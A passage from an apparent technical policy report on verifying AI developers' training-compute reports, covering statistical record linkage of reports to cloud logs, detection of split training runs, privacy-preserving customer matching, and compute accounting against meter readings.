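Here μ is 0.02% and λ is about 0.9%, but μ is misleadingly low. *Entity Resolution with Empirically Motivated Priors* (2014) notes that most linkage problems have so many correct rejections that almost any method, however bad, will have a tiny false positive rate. It instead uses the false discovery rate, the share of links that are wrong. In the hypothetical that share is about 2%, roughly a hundred times μ.

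A regulator could manage to review about 25 doubtful pairs, asking both parties for invoices or job schedules. With so few runs, officials could probably do most of the matching by hand. The main benefit of using statistics at this scale is that officials have to state how much each kind of agreement counts and apply the same standard to every developer. If the number of very large models grows as projected, saving labor will matter too.

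A link doesn't show that the developer's figure is right. The 9% gap in the first invented case would count as agreement here, even though the two figures fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold. The rule automatically links only pairs whose chip-hours are within 10% of each other, so the linked pairs can't be used to estimate how often honest records differ by more. The three or so true matches with bigger gaps go to human review, along with about nine non-matches that look the same.

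A verifier could avoid this by leaving chip-hours out of the matching and comparing them only afterwards. The remaining three fields give a ratio of about 230 and a match probability of about 74%. That is too low to act on, so the verifier would need another identifying field. Where such a field exists, this approach seems better, because the verifier wouldn't be using the reported chip-hours to choose the record it checks them against.

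### When fields move together

Suppose the provider opens a new data center and rents it out in equal blocks, all starting on the same day. Two unrelated customers could then have nearly the same chip-hours and start date. The match in chip-hours and the match in start date would have a single cause, even though nobody altered any records.

In an extreme case, start dates agree whenever chip-hours do, for both matches and non-matches. The chance of agreement on both fields is then 90% for a matching pair and 5% for a non-matching pair, rather than the 5% of 5% that independence would give for non-matches. The joint ratio for the two fields falls from 342 to 18, and the combined ratio falls from 4,150 to about 218. The probability that the pair matches is then about 73%. A verifier who assumed the fields were independent would calculate 98%, and would expect half a false link when there were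 really about nine.

Murray found clear evidence of such dependence in RLdata10000, a standard test file of 10,000 synthetic records with names and birth dates generated from German population data. A thousand of the records are corrupted copies of others. Murray tested whether agreement on first names was independent of agreement on last names among the true matches, and got a chi-square statistic of 162. In a two-by-two comparison, independent fields would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in 20. Murray couldn't identify the cause because details of how the records were corrupted aren't available.

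Dasylva and colleagues measured how much error such dependence can cause. They simulated two registers of 32,000 people with 15 yes-or-no fields, and estimated how many unrelated records would look identical to a given person's. A model that assumed the fields were independent was off by about 2.5% when they were, but underestimated the number of such records by 27.9% when the fields were dependent. In the dependent case, its estimate of how often true matches agreed on every field was only 4.6% too low.

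Binette and Steorts report that the error rates people set under the Fellegi-Sunter model don't hold in practice, partly because of the model's simplifying assumptions. When the US Census Bureau matched the 1990 census to a follow-up survey, staff chose the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs.

Dependence can make the probabilities wrong without changing the ranking of pairs. The pair in the hypothetical is among the most likely matches whether its probability is 98% or 73%. The error may not matter if the verifier only wants to know which log entry to examine first, but it does matter if the verifier tells a court that the link is 98% certain.

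Dependence between fields also matters less when other fields are very informative. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues that compared the standard model with one that allowed for dependence. Doing so improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling records apart, but made little difference when they were good at it. In the hypothetical, suppose both files also contained an account reference with an m of 0.95 and a u of 0.001, so that agreement on it multiplied the odds of a match by 950. The match probability would then exceed 99.9% whether or not chip-hours and start dates were correlated.

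Training-run records are likely to be hard to match unless they contain an identifier such as an account reference. Chip type, region and start date all depend on where and when a provider has spare capacity, so several customers may well share all three.

### Estimating m and u without known matches

In practice, a verifier would have to estimate m and u, often without any known matches. The standard tool is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two calculations. Starting from guesses for m, u and the share of pairs that match, it calculates each pair's match probability. It then recalculates m for each field as the rate of agreement across all pairs, weighting each pair by its match probability. It recalculates u the same way, weighting each pair by the probability that it doesn't match, and updates the share of matches. It repeats both calculations until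 the estimates barely change.

The algorithm works because matching records tend to agree on several fields at once, so matching pairs form a cluster with more joint agreement than chance would produce. This is also why dependence between fields is so damaging. If chip-hours and start dates agree together because of how a provider rents out its buildings, the algorithm can wrongly treat that pattern as evidence of a match.

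More complex models can allow fields to be dependent, but they have more unknowns to estimate. Three yes-or-no fields produce eight possible patterns and so seven independent frequencies, just enough for three m values, three u values and the share of matches. A fourth field gives 15 frequencies for nine unknowns. However, Dasylva and colleagues warn that having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer. They say that over 50 years, researchers have successfully used models with dependent fields, without known matches, in only a handful of studies.

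The bigger problem for training runs is the small number of matches. Nearly all of the 2,400 pairs are non-matches, so u is fairly easy to estimate, although the pairs overlap and therefore aren't 2,400 independent pieces of evidence. Estimates of m depend on just 30 matches. Even if the verifier knew which pairs matched, its estimate of m for chip-hours would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

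The problem would be worse for chip type. With an m of 0.99, there is a 74% chance that all 30 true matches agree on chip type. The verifier would then estimate m as exactly 1, which makes the weight for disagreement minus infinity. If a clerk later entered the wrong chip for a real run, the verifier could not match the run's report to its record, however well the other fields agreed.

Sadinle lists conditions under which William Winkler, who worked on large files at the US Census Bureau, found that this approach gives good results. More than 5% of pairs should be matches, matches and non-matches should be well separated, errors should be fairly rare, and there should be enough redundant fields to make up for errors in other fields. In the hypothetical, only 1.25% of pairs are matches, so it fails the first condition. If each report can match only one log entry and vice versa, a log with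 more than 20 entries can't reach 5% unless blocking removes many of the pairs. The condition about redundant fields also looks hard to meet, since a training run has no equivalent of a full name, home address and birth date.

The 5% rule has exceptions. In the independent-fields simulation by Dasylva and colleagues, the algorithm gave good estimates even though only one pair in 32,000 was a match. But the researchers supplied the true share of matches, and the data contained over a billion pairs, including 32,000 matches. A regulator with 30 matches can't expect estimates that good.

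Another weakness is that the algorithm always finds two groups, even when the files have no records in common. Sadinle points this out, as do Farley and Gutman (2020) in *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers*. If none of the 40 reported runs took place at this provider, the algorithm would still divide the 2,400 pairs into a more similar and a less similar group. A verifier who took the more similar group for matches would wrongly conclude that the provider's log supported the reports.

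### Using known matches and expert judgment

The most direct remedy is to collect pairs known to match. Some developers and providers could agree to label their runs with a shared number. The verifier would hide this number during matching, then use it to measure m. Binette and Steorts describe Belin and Rubin's 1995 method, which uses labeled pairs in this way to set thresholds and estimate error rates.

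To estimate an m of 0.90 to within five percentage points, the verifier would need about 140 known matches. There aren't that many very large runs, so most of the matches would have to come from smaller runs, which might have different errors, for example because they are interrupted less often. Developers who volunteer may also keep better records than others. If so, the verifier would set m too high and treat other developers' ordinary record-keeping errors as stronger evidence against a match than they are.

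Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, estimate the share of false links by linking real records together with synthetic ones. Any link to a synthetic record must be false, so these links help estimate how many links among the real records are false. This needs no labeled pairs, but the synthetic records have to resemble real ones. For training runs, they would have to reproduce patterns like the shared start dates at a new data center, or the linkage would look more reliable than it is.

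Expert judgment can stand in for some of the missing data. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, which expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, and then updates it with the data. Suppose engineers think true matches agree on chip type about 98% of the time, and that their opinion should count as much as 100 observed matches. After 30 matches that all agree, the estimate of m becomes 128 out of 130, or 98.5%. A disagreement on chip type then has a weight of about −5.3, which is still strong evidence against a match but no longer rules one out.

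With only 30 matches, the engineers' opinion counts for more than three times as much as the data. The verifier should therefore publish the prior and show how the results change under other priors. An accused developer could reasonably ask who chose the prior.

### Matching all the runs at once

The Fellegi-Sunter rule considers each pair separately, which can produce impossible results. If the report of 16,000 chips agrees on every field with two log entries, the rule gives each entry a 98% chance of being the match. But the report describes only one run, so at most one entry can match. The evidence is the same for both, so each should get just under 50%.

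In 1989, Matthew Jaro proposed solving this by choosing the set of one-to-one links with the highest total weight before applying the threshold. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show whether another set of links was almost as good.

Sadinle builds the one-to-one rule into the model and estimates the whole pattern of links between the two files. The software samples many patterns in proportion to their probability given the data, re-estimating m and u as it does so. The probability of a link is the share of sampled patterns that include it. If a different report agrees fully with the first log entry and with no other, most patterns will link the two. The report of 16,000 chips will then usually be linked to the second entry, and the probability of that link will rise from just under 50% to well above 90%.

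The model also needs a prior for how many records the files have in common. Sadinle notes that treating every possible pattern of matches as equally likely leads to more false matches when the true overlap is small. A verifier should therefore base the prior on how many of the 40 runs probably took place at this provider, instead of using a default setting. Sadinle's method outperformed the traditional approach in tests across a range of scenarios, but those tests also used records about people.

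Sadinle's method lets the user assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and to leaving a record for human review. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a false link, 1 for a missed link and 0.1 for a review. Linking a pair with a 98% match probability has an expected penalty of 0.02 × 4, or 0.08, which is lower than the penalty for a review. At 73%, the expected penalty would be 1.08 for linking and 0.73 for rejecting, so a person should review the pair. In this example, correcting for dependence between chip-hours and start dates would change the decision. *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) describes leaving pairs undecided as often undesirable, but a regulator has good reason to want that option when the alternative might be a wrongful accusation.

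That 2020 method also lets disagreement rates differ between records, which might suit compute reports because some developers will keep much better records than others. But it would add unknowns when there is already too little data, so a verifier with 30 matches probably couldn't use it without strong priors.

Farley and Gutman go further and use information that appears in only one of the files. For example, a developer might report a model's parameters and training tokens, while the provider records chip-hours. Parameters and tokens predict chip-hours, so the prediction could help identify the right log entry. For a verifier, this has the same drawback as matching on chip-hours. It favors the log entry that makes the developer's figures look consistent, which weakens any later check of their consistency.

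Bayesian methods are especially useful for carrying uncertainty about the links into later calculations. In *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage*, Hu and Reiter (2025) use Sadinle's model to generate several plausible linked files, analyze each one and combine the results. The final margin of error reflects both the uncertainty in each file's result and the differences between those results.

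Suppose a verifier wants to know how far the provider's chip-hours typically exceed what developers report. Five plausible linked files give average excesses of 5%, 6%, 6%, 7% and 11%, each with a standard error of two percentage points. The combined estimate is 7%, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. A verifier who used only one file would report a standard error of two points, ignoring the uncertainty about which records belong together, and might wrongly conclude that a developer's gap was unusual.

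Hu and Reiter also use the relationship under study to identify links that are probably false. In their simulations, this worked about as well as having perfect links when one variable explained at least 60% of the variation in the other. When it explained 30% or less, the method needed some links already known to be correct, called seeds. A regulator could get seeds from the volunteers it used to estimate m.

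Bayesian matching can be slow on large files. Hu and Reiter cite work from 2025 that makes it fast enough for millions of records by relaxing the one-to-one rule. A verifier with only a few dozen runs to match doesn't need the extra speed, so it can keep the rule if each run appears only once in each file. Cloud logs may not meet that condition, because a provider can record one run as several jobs.

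## Linking records across cloud providers, developers and regulators

Matching each report to a single record fails when a cloud provider logs one training run as three jobs, or when a developer splits the run between two providers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that billing records cover only one provider's customers. These records leave out chips that developers own, and nobody combines the records across providers. A verifier may therefore have to match one report to a group of records from several companies.

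### One report, several log entries

Accountants face a similar problem when one bank payment settles several invoices. *The Subset Sum Matching Problem* (Wu, Torres and colleagues, 2025) defines the task mathematically as matching groups of numbers from one list with groups from another, so that the totals in each match differ by no more than a given tolerance and each number is used at most once. Even deciding whether one match exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

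A computer can easily check one report against twenty log entries, but far too many groups of entries fit the report. Twenty entries form 1,048,575 possible groups. If the entries' sizes were spread evenly between 1 and 5 million chip-hours and the developer reported 34.6 million, roughly 320,000 groups would come within 10% of the report. About 3,000 would come within 0.1%, which is closer than honest records usually get.

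This makes the linkage weight for chip-hours almost useless. In the earlier example, a single unrelated entry would agree only 5% of the time, but when the verifier can choose from a million groups, some wrong group will nearly always agree.

The verifier therefore has to narrow down the entries before adding any up. If only five entries fit the developer's account and dates, they form 31 possible groups, few enough for a person to check. It would be simpler still if the developer listed its job numbers in the report. The verifier could then check the sum directly, but would still have to look for jobs the developer left out.

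Different providers may also use different chips. One chip can do as much computation in an hour as another does in two, so the verifier has to convert each entry to FLOP before adding them, using a separate MFU for each conversion.

### Two developers, or two regulators

Suppose one developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a partner continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company's cloud records show that much. If each reports only its own share, no report shows the total. If both report the total, a regulator that adds up the reports counts the compute twice.

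Keeping separate ID numbers for models, runs and jobs would solve most of this. Each run's record would name the company that carried it out and the model it started from. The regulator could then trace a model back through the runs that produced it and count each run once.

A similar problem arises when one developer reports the same model to two regulators. Suppose the developer reports 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to the EU, including the compute used to generate synthetic data, and 9 × 10^25 to another regulator with a narrower definition. It could have reported both figures honestly. The dates may differ too, because California's transparency report is due when a model is released, and the EU's deadline can fall well before that. The EU notice might also come from a European subsidiary and use the model's development name.

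Using ordinary record linkage, regulators could easily mistake these for reports on two models and overestimate how much compute developers had declared. If they linked the reports but ignored the definitions, they might accuse the developer of hiding a quarter of its compute. A shared model number would prevent the first mistake, and listing synthetic data on a separate line would prevent the second. The conflict is mostly hypothetical for now because the three US state laws don't require a compute figure.

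### Adding up a customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find large runs that appear in the records as smaller ones. They call this practice compute structuring, after the financial crime of breaking up a large payment to avoid a reporting rule. Their design has five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
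- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading the customer's code.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

The fourth assumption is the furthest from current practice. Seferis and Fist say that providers only partially meet it today, and that the main obstacles are political and legal.

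The design first sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". A job that the customer declares as training is classed as training. For other jobs, the provider checks total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines against thresholds. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that reaches only one or two of them counts as potentially training.

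Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10^24, although the legal line they use is 10^26. A filter at the legal line would miss ten jobs of 2 × 10^25 each, which together exceed that line and are the kind of case the design is meant to find. With the lower filter, a run at the legal line would have to be split into more than 100 pieces for every piece to fall below the threshold. At their peak rate, 1,000 of the chips from the earlier examples could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days. The design calculates totals from the peak rate, so the provider doesn't need to know the customer's MFU, but the totals overstate the useful arithmetic.

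The next step adds up a customer's possible training jobs in three ways: jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and both kinds together. The customer goes on a list for inspection if any total reaches the legal threshold, or if the operations per second are high enough to train a frontier model within three to four years.

Suppose a customer runs a job of 4 × 10^25 operations at one provider from January to March. From April to June, it runs a job of 3 × 10^25 at a second provider and one of 4 × 10^25 at a third, and these two jobs exchange a lot of data. No two of the jobs add up to 10^26, but all three total 1.1 × 10^26, so the design flags the customer.

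### How well the argument holds up

Seferis and Fist argue for their claims but don't test them on data. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. Other researchers have done laboratory tests on a separate question, how accurately measurements can identify training.

One of the better arguments is that disguising a training job as another kind of work can add activity but can't reduce the computation that training needs. This seems right for total operations, as long as the provider's measurements are accurate.

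The design is much weaker at distinguishing one large training run from many smaller runs by the same customer. It requires evidence of data exchange between jobs that run at the same time, but not between jobs that run in sequence. Suppose a company trains twenty unrelated models one after another, using 6 × 10^24 operations for each. Any 17 of them total more than 10^26 operations, and 1,351 of the roughly one million possible groups exceed that threshold. The design would flag this company, and an inspector would have no particular group to start with. Records of model files moving from one job to the next would help, and providers already measure data entering and leaving their systems.

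The test of operations per second could produce even more false alarms. Reaching 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, the peak rate of roughly 1,060 chips. As written, the design would flag any customer who used that many chips at once, even for an afternoon. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but renting 1,000 chips briefly costs far less. The proposal would need a way to rank flagged customers before a regulator could use it.

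The check on simultaneous jobs can also miss training runs. It works because copies of a model normally have to exchange huge amounts of data during training, so methods that need less communication leave less traffic to detect. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold, but only on models with up to a billion parameters. They expect even a thousandfold cut to leave detectable traffic at frontier scale, but acknowledge that their approach would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them later.

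Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, found that one low-communication training method cut the traffic between two machines about a hundredfold, but the remaining traffic was still clearly distinguishable from that of a finished model answering requests. This supports Seferis and Fist's expectation only weakly, because the test used four chips and measured traffic inside one cluster, not between cloud companies. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that further advances could bring training traffic below interconnect limits. A verifier could respond by lowering the amount of data exchange that counts as suspicious, but would then flag more customers who were just copying datasets or backups.

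### Which accounts belong to the same customer

The adding-up step starts from one customer's jobs, so someone must first work out which accounts belong to that customer. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. Unless its accounts were linked, a company could use 40% of the threshold at each of three providers, or 120% in total, without triggering a warning set at 50%, because each provider would see only its own part.

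Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could protect privacy by reporting customer numbers instead of legal names. This works only if every provider uses the same number for the same customer. Assigning those numbers is itself a record linkage problem, one that involves matching company names and addresses instead of chip-hours and start dates.

Errors in linking records carry over into the compute totals. Suppose a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is split equally among four accounts, and the verifier has an independent 90% chance of connecting each of the other three to the first. The verifier will connect all four only 73% of the time. If it misses even one, the total is at most 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Wrongly merging two customers' records makes the total too high and can make it look as if a large run took place when none did.

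The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) indicates what "know your customer" (KYC) information could be available for this matching. The rule, which was still a proposal in March 2025, would require US cloud providers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It also covers beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25% of it. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to run similar programs.

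Ownership data could connect subsidiaries with unrelated names. It could also wrongly link rival developers, since an investor with 25% of each would appear as an owner of both. The rule also exempts customers whose owners are all US persons, so it would provide no identity data on many American developers.

The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2024) objected that malicious customers can supply valid company and identity details. A verified name is therefore not proof of who controls an account. The objection is weaker against using the data to link accounts, because several accounts can still share a payment method or an owner even if each is backed by a valid company.

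### Matching customers without sharing their names

Suppose two providers want to know whether they share a customer called Northfield AI, without showing each other their customer lists. Several methods allow this, and they differ in how much they reveal and how well they handle errors.

The simplest way to match names without revealing them is a keyed hash. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length code that looks random, and a keyed hash makes the code depend on a secret key as well. Two providers that share a key get the same code for the same name, so a third party can compare codes instead of names. It learns which codes appear in both providers' files and how often. It must not have the key, because there are so few large AI developers that it could hash all their names and look for matches.

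Small differences between records prevent keyed hashes from matching. "Northfield AI Ltd" and "Northfield AI Limited" produce unrelated codes unless both providers standardize names first. Providers can round chip-hours into bands before encoding them, but 39.9 million and 40.1 million may still fall into different bands.

*Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters* (Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher, 2009) introduced an encoding that tolerates spelling errors. It breaks a name into short overlapping pieces, such as pairs of letters. Several keyed hash functions assign each piece to positions in a row of zeros, and the software changes those positions to ones. Similar names share many pieces, so their rows look alike. "Northfield" has nine letter pairs and the misspelling "Nothfield" has eight, of which seven are the same. A common similarity score doubles the number of shared pairs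 and divides by the two names' combined total, giving 14/17, or 0.82. Comparing the encoded rows gives roughly the same score without revealing the letters.

Linking encoded records works well for records about people. Randall, Wichmann and colleagues (2022), in *A blinded evaluation of privacy preserving record linkage with Bloom filters*, linked 68,955 Australian death records to 5.6 million hospital records. The team that linked the encoded files could not see the names or the correct matches. For 99.3% of the death records, it found exactly the same hospital records as a second team that could see the names. It missed many links because the two teams had set up blocking differently, and others because of name variants such as Elizabeth and Liz.

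Company records could be harder to link because encoding the spelling of names can't connect Northfield AI to a subsidiary called Blue Harbor Holdings. The standard encoding also compares characters, not quantities, so it doesn't show that 39.9 million and 40.1 million are close. Randall and colleagues warn that errors are more difficult to notice when staff can't read the records.

Error-tolerant encodings can also reveal the names they encode, because common names produce common patterns that an attacker can compare with known name frequencies. Kroll and Steinmetzer broke encodings built from several identifiers in *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (2014). Combining all the fields of a record into one row makes such attacks harder. But according to *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure*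 (2024), it hides whether a difference comes from one field or several and can make the matching less accurate. Randall and colleagues would release encoded records only to a trusted third party, with legal and contractual safeguards.

Private set intersection reveals less, because it lets two parties find out what their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In *On Deploying Secure Computing*, Ion, Kreuter and colleagues describe a version that Google has used for years to measure how much people spend after seeing an advertisement. Each party scrambles its identifiers with a secret key, and the other party scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so identifiers that were the same before scrambling are still the same afterward, and the parties can count the matches. One party also attaches a number to each identifier, encrypted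 so that the parties can add up the numbers for the matches and decrypt only the total.

A regulator could use this method to learn how many companies on its list rent chips from a provider and how many chip-hours they use in total. It would not learn which companies they were, and the provider would not see the list. Ion and colleagues put the cost at less than a tenth of a cent for two lists of 100,000 entries.

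But a combined total doesn't show whether any one company crossed a threshold. The regulator could run the calculation separately for each company, but that would reveal each company's usage, which the method was supposed to hide. The method is therefore better suited to checking combined totals than to finding individual runs.

It also requires both parties to use the same identifiers from the start, so a misspelled name won't match. Ion and colleagues treat finding common identifiers as a separate problem. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) explores one way to solve it, which is to give similar records the same code before comparing them.

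Google's version assumes that both parties follow the procedure, though they may try to learn each other's data. *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality*, by Miao, Patel and colleagues, presents a version that protects against parties who break the rules. Neither version can stop a provider from entering a false number of chip-hours.

With fewer than ten providers and perhaps a few dozen very large customers, a regulator that is allowed to see the names probably doesn't need the encodings. It could assign customer numbers by hand and ask about doubtful cases. They are more useful when nobody will accept a single body holding all the names, as might happen between governments.

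### Objections to sharing records

Some objections are legal. USCBC argued that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, generally bars cloud providers from disclosing customer records without legal process. It also said collecting and sharing the data could conflict with existing contracts and other countries' privacy laws. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, argued that the proposed rule risked going beyond the powers Congress had granted. Encoding names wouldn't necessarily settle these objections, because an encoded record may still count as a customer record.

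Other objections concern security and cost. The Global Network Initiative warned that large stores of customer data would attract cyberattacks and government demands for the data. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft called parts of the proposed data collection "burdensome and ineffective". The critics were responding to a rule aimed mainly at foreign hackers, and most of the data it covers is about identity. A scheme limited to the few customers with very large jobs would affect far fewer people, so the privacy objections to it would be weaker.

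Heim and colleagues note that oversight through US cloud providers could make foreign customers, including public bodies, less willing to use those providers. If only some countries take part, AI development could also move to places with weaker oversight, where the verifier would have no records to link.

As a compromise, providers could share information through a consortium. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) studied this as a way for providers to earn an exemption from the rule's customer identification requirements. A consortium could also assign the shared customer numbers that Seferis and Fist's design needs. However, some members would train large models themselves, so the consortium's records would be no more independent than those members' own cloud logs.

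## Checking totals and estimating unreported runs

Record linkage can support a report a developer filed, but an undeclared run has no report to link. A verifier can look for undeclared runs through compute accounting, which compares the compute that known chips supplied with the compute that declared uses account for. If the declared work took up all the time the known chips were running, those chips had no time for undeclared runs.

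Scher and Thiergart describe a process in which a data center operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents this as a way for a developer to prove that it has not trained a model above some FLOP threshold. The developer has to show that none of its workloads contributed to such a run and that those workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centers.

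Baker and colleagues would count chips rather than some other resource because high-end AI chips take up a lot of space and have fairly specialized uses. Electricity has many other uses, and datasets and algorithms take up very little space, so accounting for those resources would mean looking into much more unrelated activity.

### Three ways to add up a cluster's work

No meter shows how many operations a chip has performed, and utilization varies widely between workloads. Baker and colleagues propose three methods of compute accounting, all of which assume that the verifier has already confirmed the declared operations, for example by re-running part of the work.

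| Method | What the verifier estimates for the whole cluster | How much of it the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed efficiency | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU) |
| Hardware operations | All operations the chips performed, including repeated ones | Declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU) |
| Physical signature | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose readings match the pattern expected from a declared job |

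The assumed-efficiency method needs the simplest measurements. Electricity meters on the units that supply power to each server could show when chips are active, and cameras and tamper-evident packaging could protect the meters. The verifier must also choose an MFU, and Baker and colleagues recommend a high one. If an operator's software is more efficient than the verifier assumes, the operator will finish its declared work in fewer chip-hours than the formula allows and can use the remaining hours for undeclared work.

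The hardware-operations method doesn't require assuming an MFU, but the verifier has to estimate operations from measurements such as power draw. To do this, the verifier multiplies the energy used in each time interval by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy, then adds up the results. This ratio depends on the workload and on the chip's clock speed, since a faster clock raises power use by more than it raises output. Weather can also have a small effect, as when Meta found that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it was training Llama 3.

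This method also needs a ratio of HFU to MFU. The strictest choice is 1, which allows for no repeated operations. Inference normally has none, so the method suits clusters that mainly run finished models. In training, full recomputation gives a ratio of about 1.33. If a developer that does this declares 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, its chips will have performed 3.2 × 10^26, and a verifier using a ratio of 1 could not account for the other 8 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues suggest the rules could forbid developers from exceeding an agreed ratio, but forbidding all recomputation would make training substantially less efficient.

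A power reading may also fit several workloads. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and another could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could report 100 operations of each workload across the two servers, but the same readings would also fit 200 of each. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier accept only the more efficient combinations.

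The physical-signature method compares sensor readings, such as power draw or data traffic over time, with the pattern a declared job should produce. The verifier could find that pattern by running the job on similar hardware that it trusts. Baker and colleagues don't know whether a job could produce its usual pattern in fewer chip-hours than expected, and they recommend research into this. If it could, matching readings wouldn't prove that the declared job needed the expected number of chip-hours.

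A verifier can combine signatures with either of the other methods. For example, a software improvement that pushed MFU above the assumed level might also change the power pattern, alerting the verifier. Those other two methods don't combine well with each other for training, because one assumes the most efficient training possible and the other assumes no recomputation, which efficient training often uses.

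All three methods fail if the declared work is inflated. If a cluster performed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% MFU, overstating that total by 10% would account for about 17 million chip-hours that the declared work did not use. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for duplicate workloads and for code with calculations that serve no purpose, and they consider the latter harder to detect.

### An honest operator and a hidden run can look the same

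Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second. Over 90 days, it has 216 million chip-hours available. Meters show that the chips were active for 167 million of these and idle for the other 49 million. The operator declares jobs totaling 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the verifier confirms that figure.

At 40% MFU, a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations per hour, so the declared work accounts for all 167 million active chip-hours. At 50% MFU, the same work accounts for only 133 million. The remaining 33 million chip-hours could have been used for an unreported run of about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% MFU, nearly five times the EU's threshold.

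The verifier's conclusion depends on which MFU it assumes:

| What really happened | Verifier assumes 40% MFU | Verifier assumes 50% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| The declared jobs ran at 40% and used all the active time | Everything explained, correctly | 33 million chip-hours unexplained: false alarm |
| The declared jobs ran at 50% and a hidden run used the rest | Everything explained: hidden run missed | 33 million chip-hours unexplained, correctly |

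The meter readings and the confirmed FLOP figure are the same in both rows, so no single assumed MFU gives the right result for both. Assuming a high MFU would make an honest operator with average software appear to have unreported runs, while assuming a low one could let a large unreported run go undetected.

The verifier can narrow the range by modeling the declared jobs or looking at the MFU achieved on similar ones. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping operators reach the assumed MFU, possibly with compensation, since about 50% is already common in training. But even if the verifier established that the jobs ran at 40% to 42% MFU, the uncertainty would be about 8 million chip-hours, enough for a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

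Accounting works much better for the US states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size needs 69 million chip-hours at 40% MFU, or 56 million at 50%, and only 33 million are unexplained. Even under the strict assumption, the verifier can therefore conclude, without accusing anyone, that the cluster almost certainly didn't carry out a hidden run of that size during the 90 days.

This conclusion depends on the verifier confirming that the 49 million chip-hours were idle. Otherwise, the strict assumption would leave 83 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% MFU. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a secure "guarantee processor" that could verify that a chip was idle or offline. The verifier also has to carry unexplained time forward from one period to the next, because three 90-day periods with the same 33 million chip-hour gap could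 provide 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% MFU.

A similar problem arises if a run is split between a known cluster and somewhere the verifier doesn't know about, because each part could be small enough to pass its own check. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the run the rules are meant to catch.

An unexplained gap should usually lead to questions before penalties. Baker and colleagues list several increasingly forceful responses: asking for clarification, investigating the doubtful facility more closely, using more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases demanding that the operator switch off some chips during the investigation. They also consider partial penalties, which would deter an operator from committing a serious violation through several ambiguous gaps. But an honest operator whose gap came from inefficient software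 could reasonably object to being penalized.

### Comparing declarations with an inspector's measurements

Nuclear inspectors also have to decide whether small differences add up to something serious. A plant operator declares how much material each container holds, and inspectors measure some of the containers themselves. The inspector's difference statistic, often written D, estimates the total difference between the declared and measured amounts:

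D = number of items × average of (declared amount − measured amount) among the items checked

Suppose the cluster's 167 million active chip-hours were divided among 60 declared jobs, and a verifier independently measures 20 of them. For those 20, the declared figure is on average 50,000 chip-hours higher than the measured one. The estimated total difference across all 60 jobs, D, is then 60 × 50,000, or 3 million chip-hours. If the difference is real, the operator has overstated its declared jobs by 3 million chip-hours and could have used that time for something else.

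Whether 3 million is a lot depends on the measurement errors. Random error varies independently from job to job, so positive and negative errors tend to cancel. Systematic error affects every job in the same direction, for example when all the verifier's meters read slightly low.

Suppose random error has a standard deviation of 300,000 chip-hours per job. With 20 jobs checked, the random part of D has a standard deviation of 60 × 300,000 ÷ √20, or about 4 million chip-hours. A difference of 3 million could therefore easily occur even if the records are honest.

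Suppose the meters also share a calibration error of unknown size, with a standard deviation of 3%, or 5 million chip-hours out of 167 million. The verifier combines the two standard deviations by adding their squares and taking the square root. The figures below are in millions of chip-hours.

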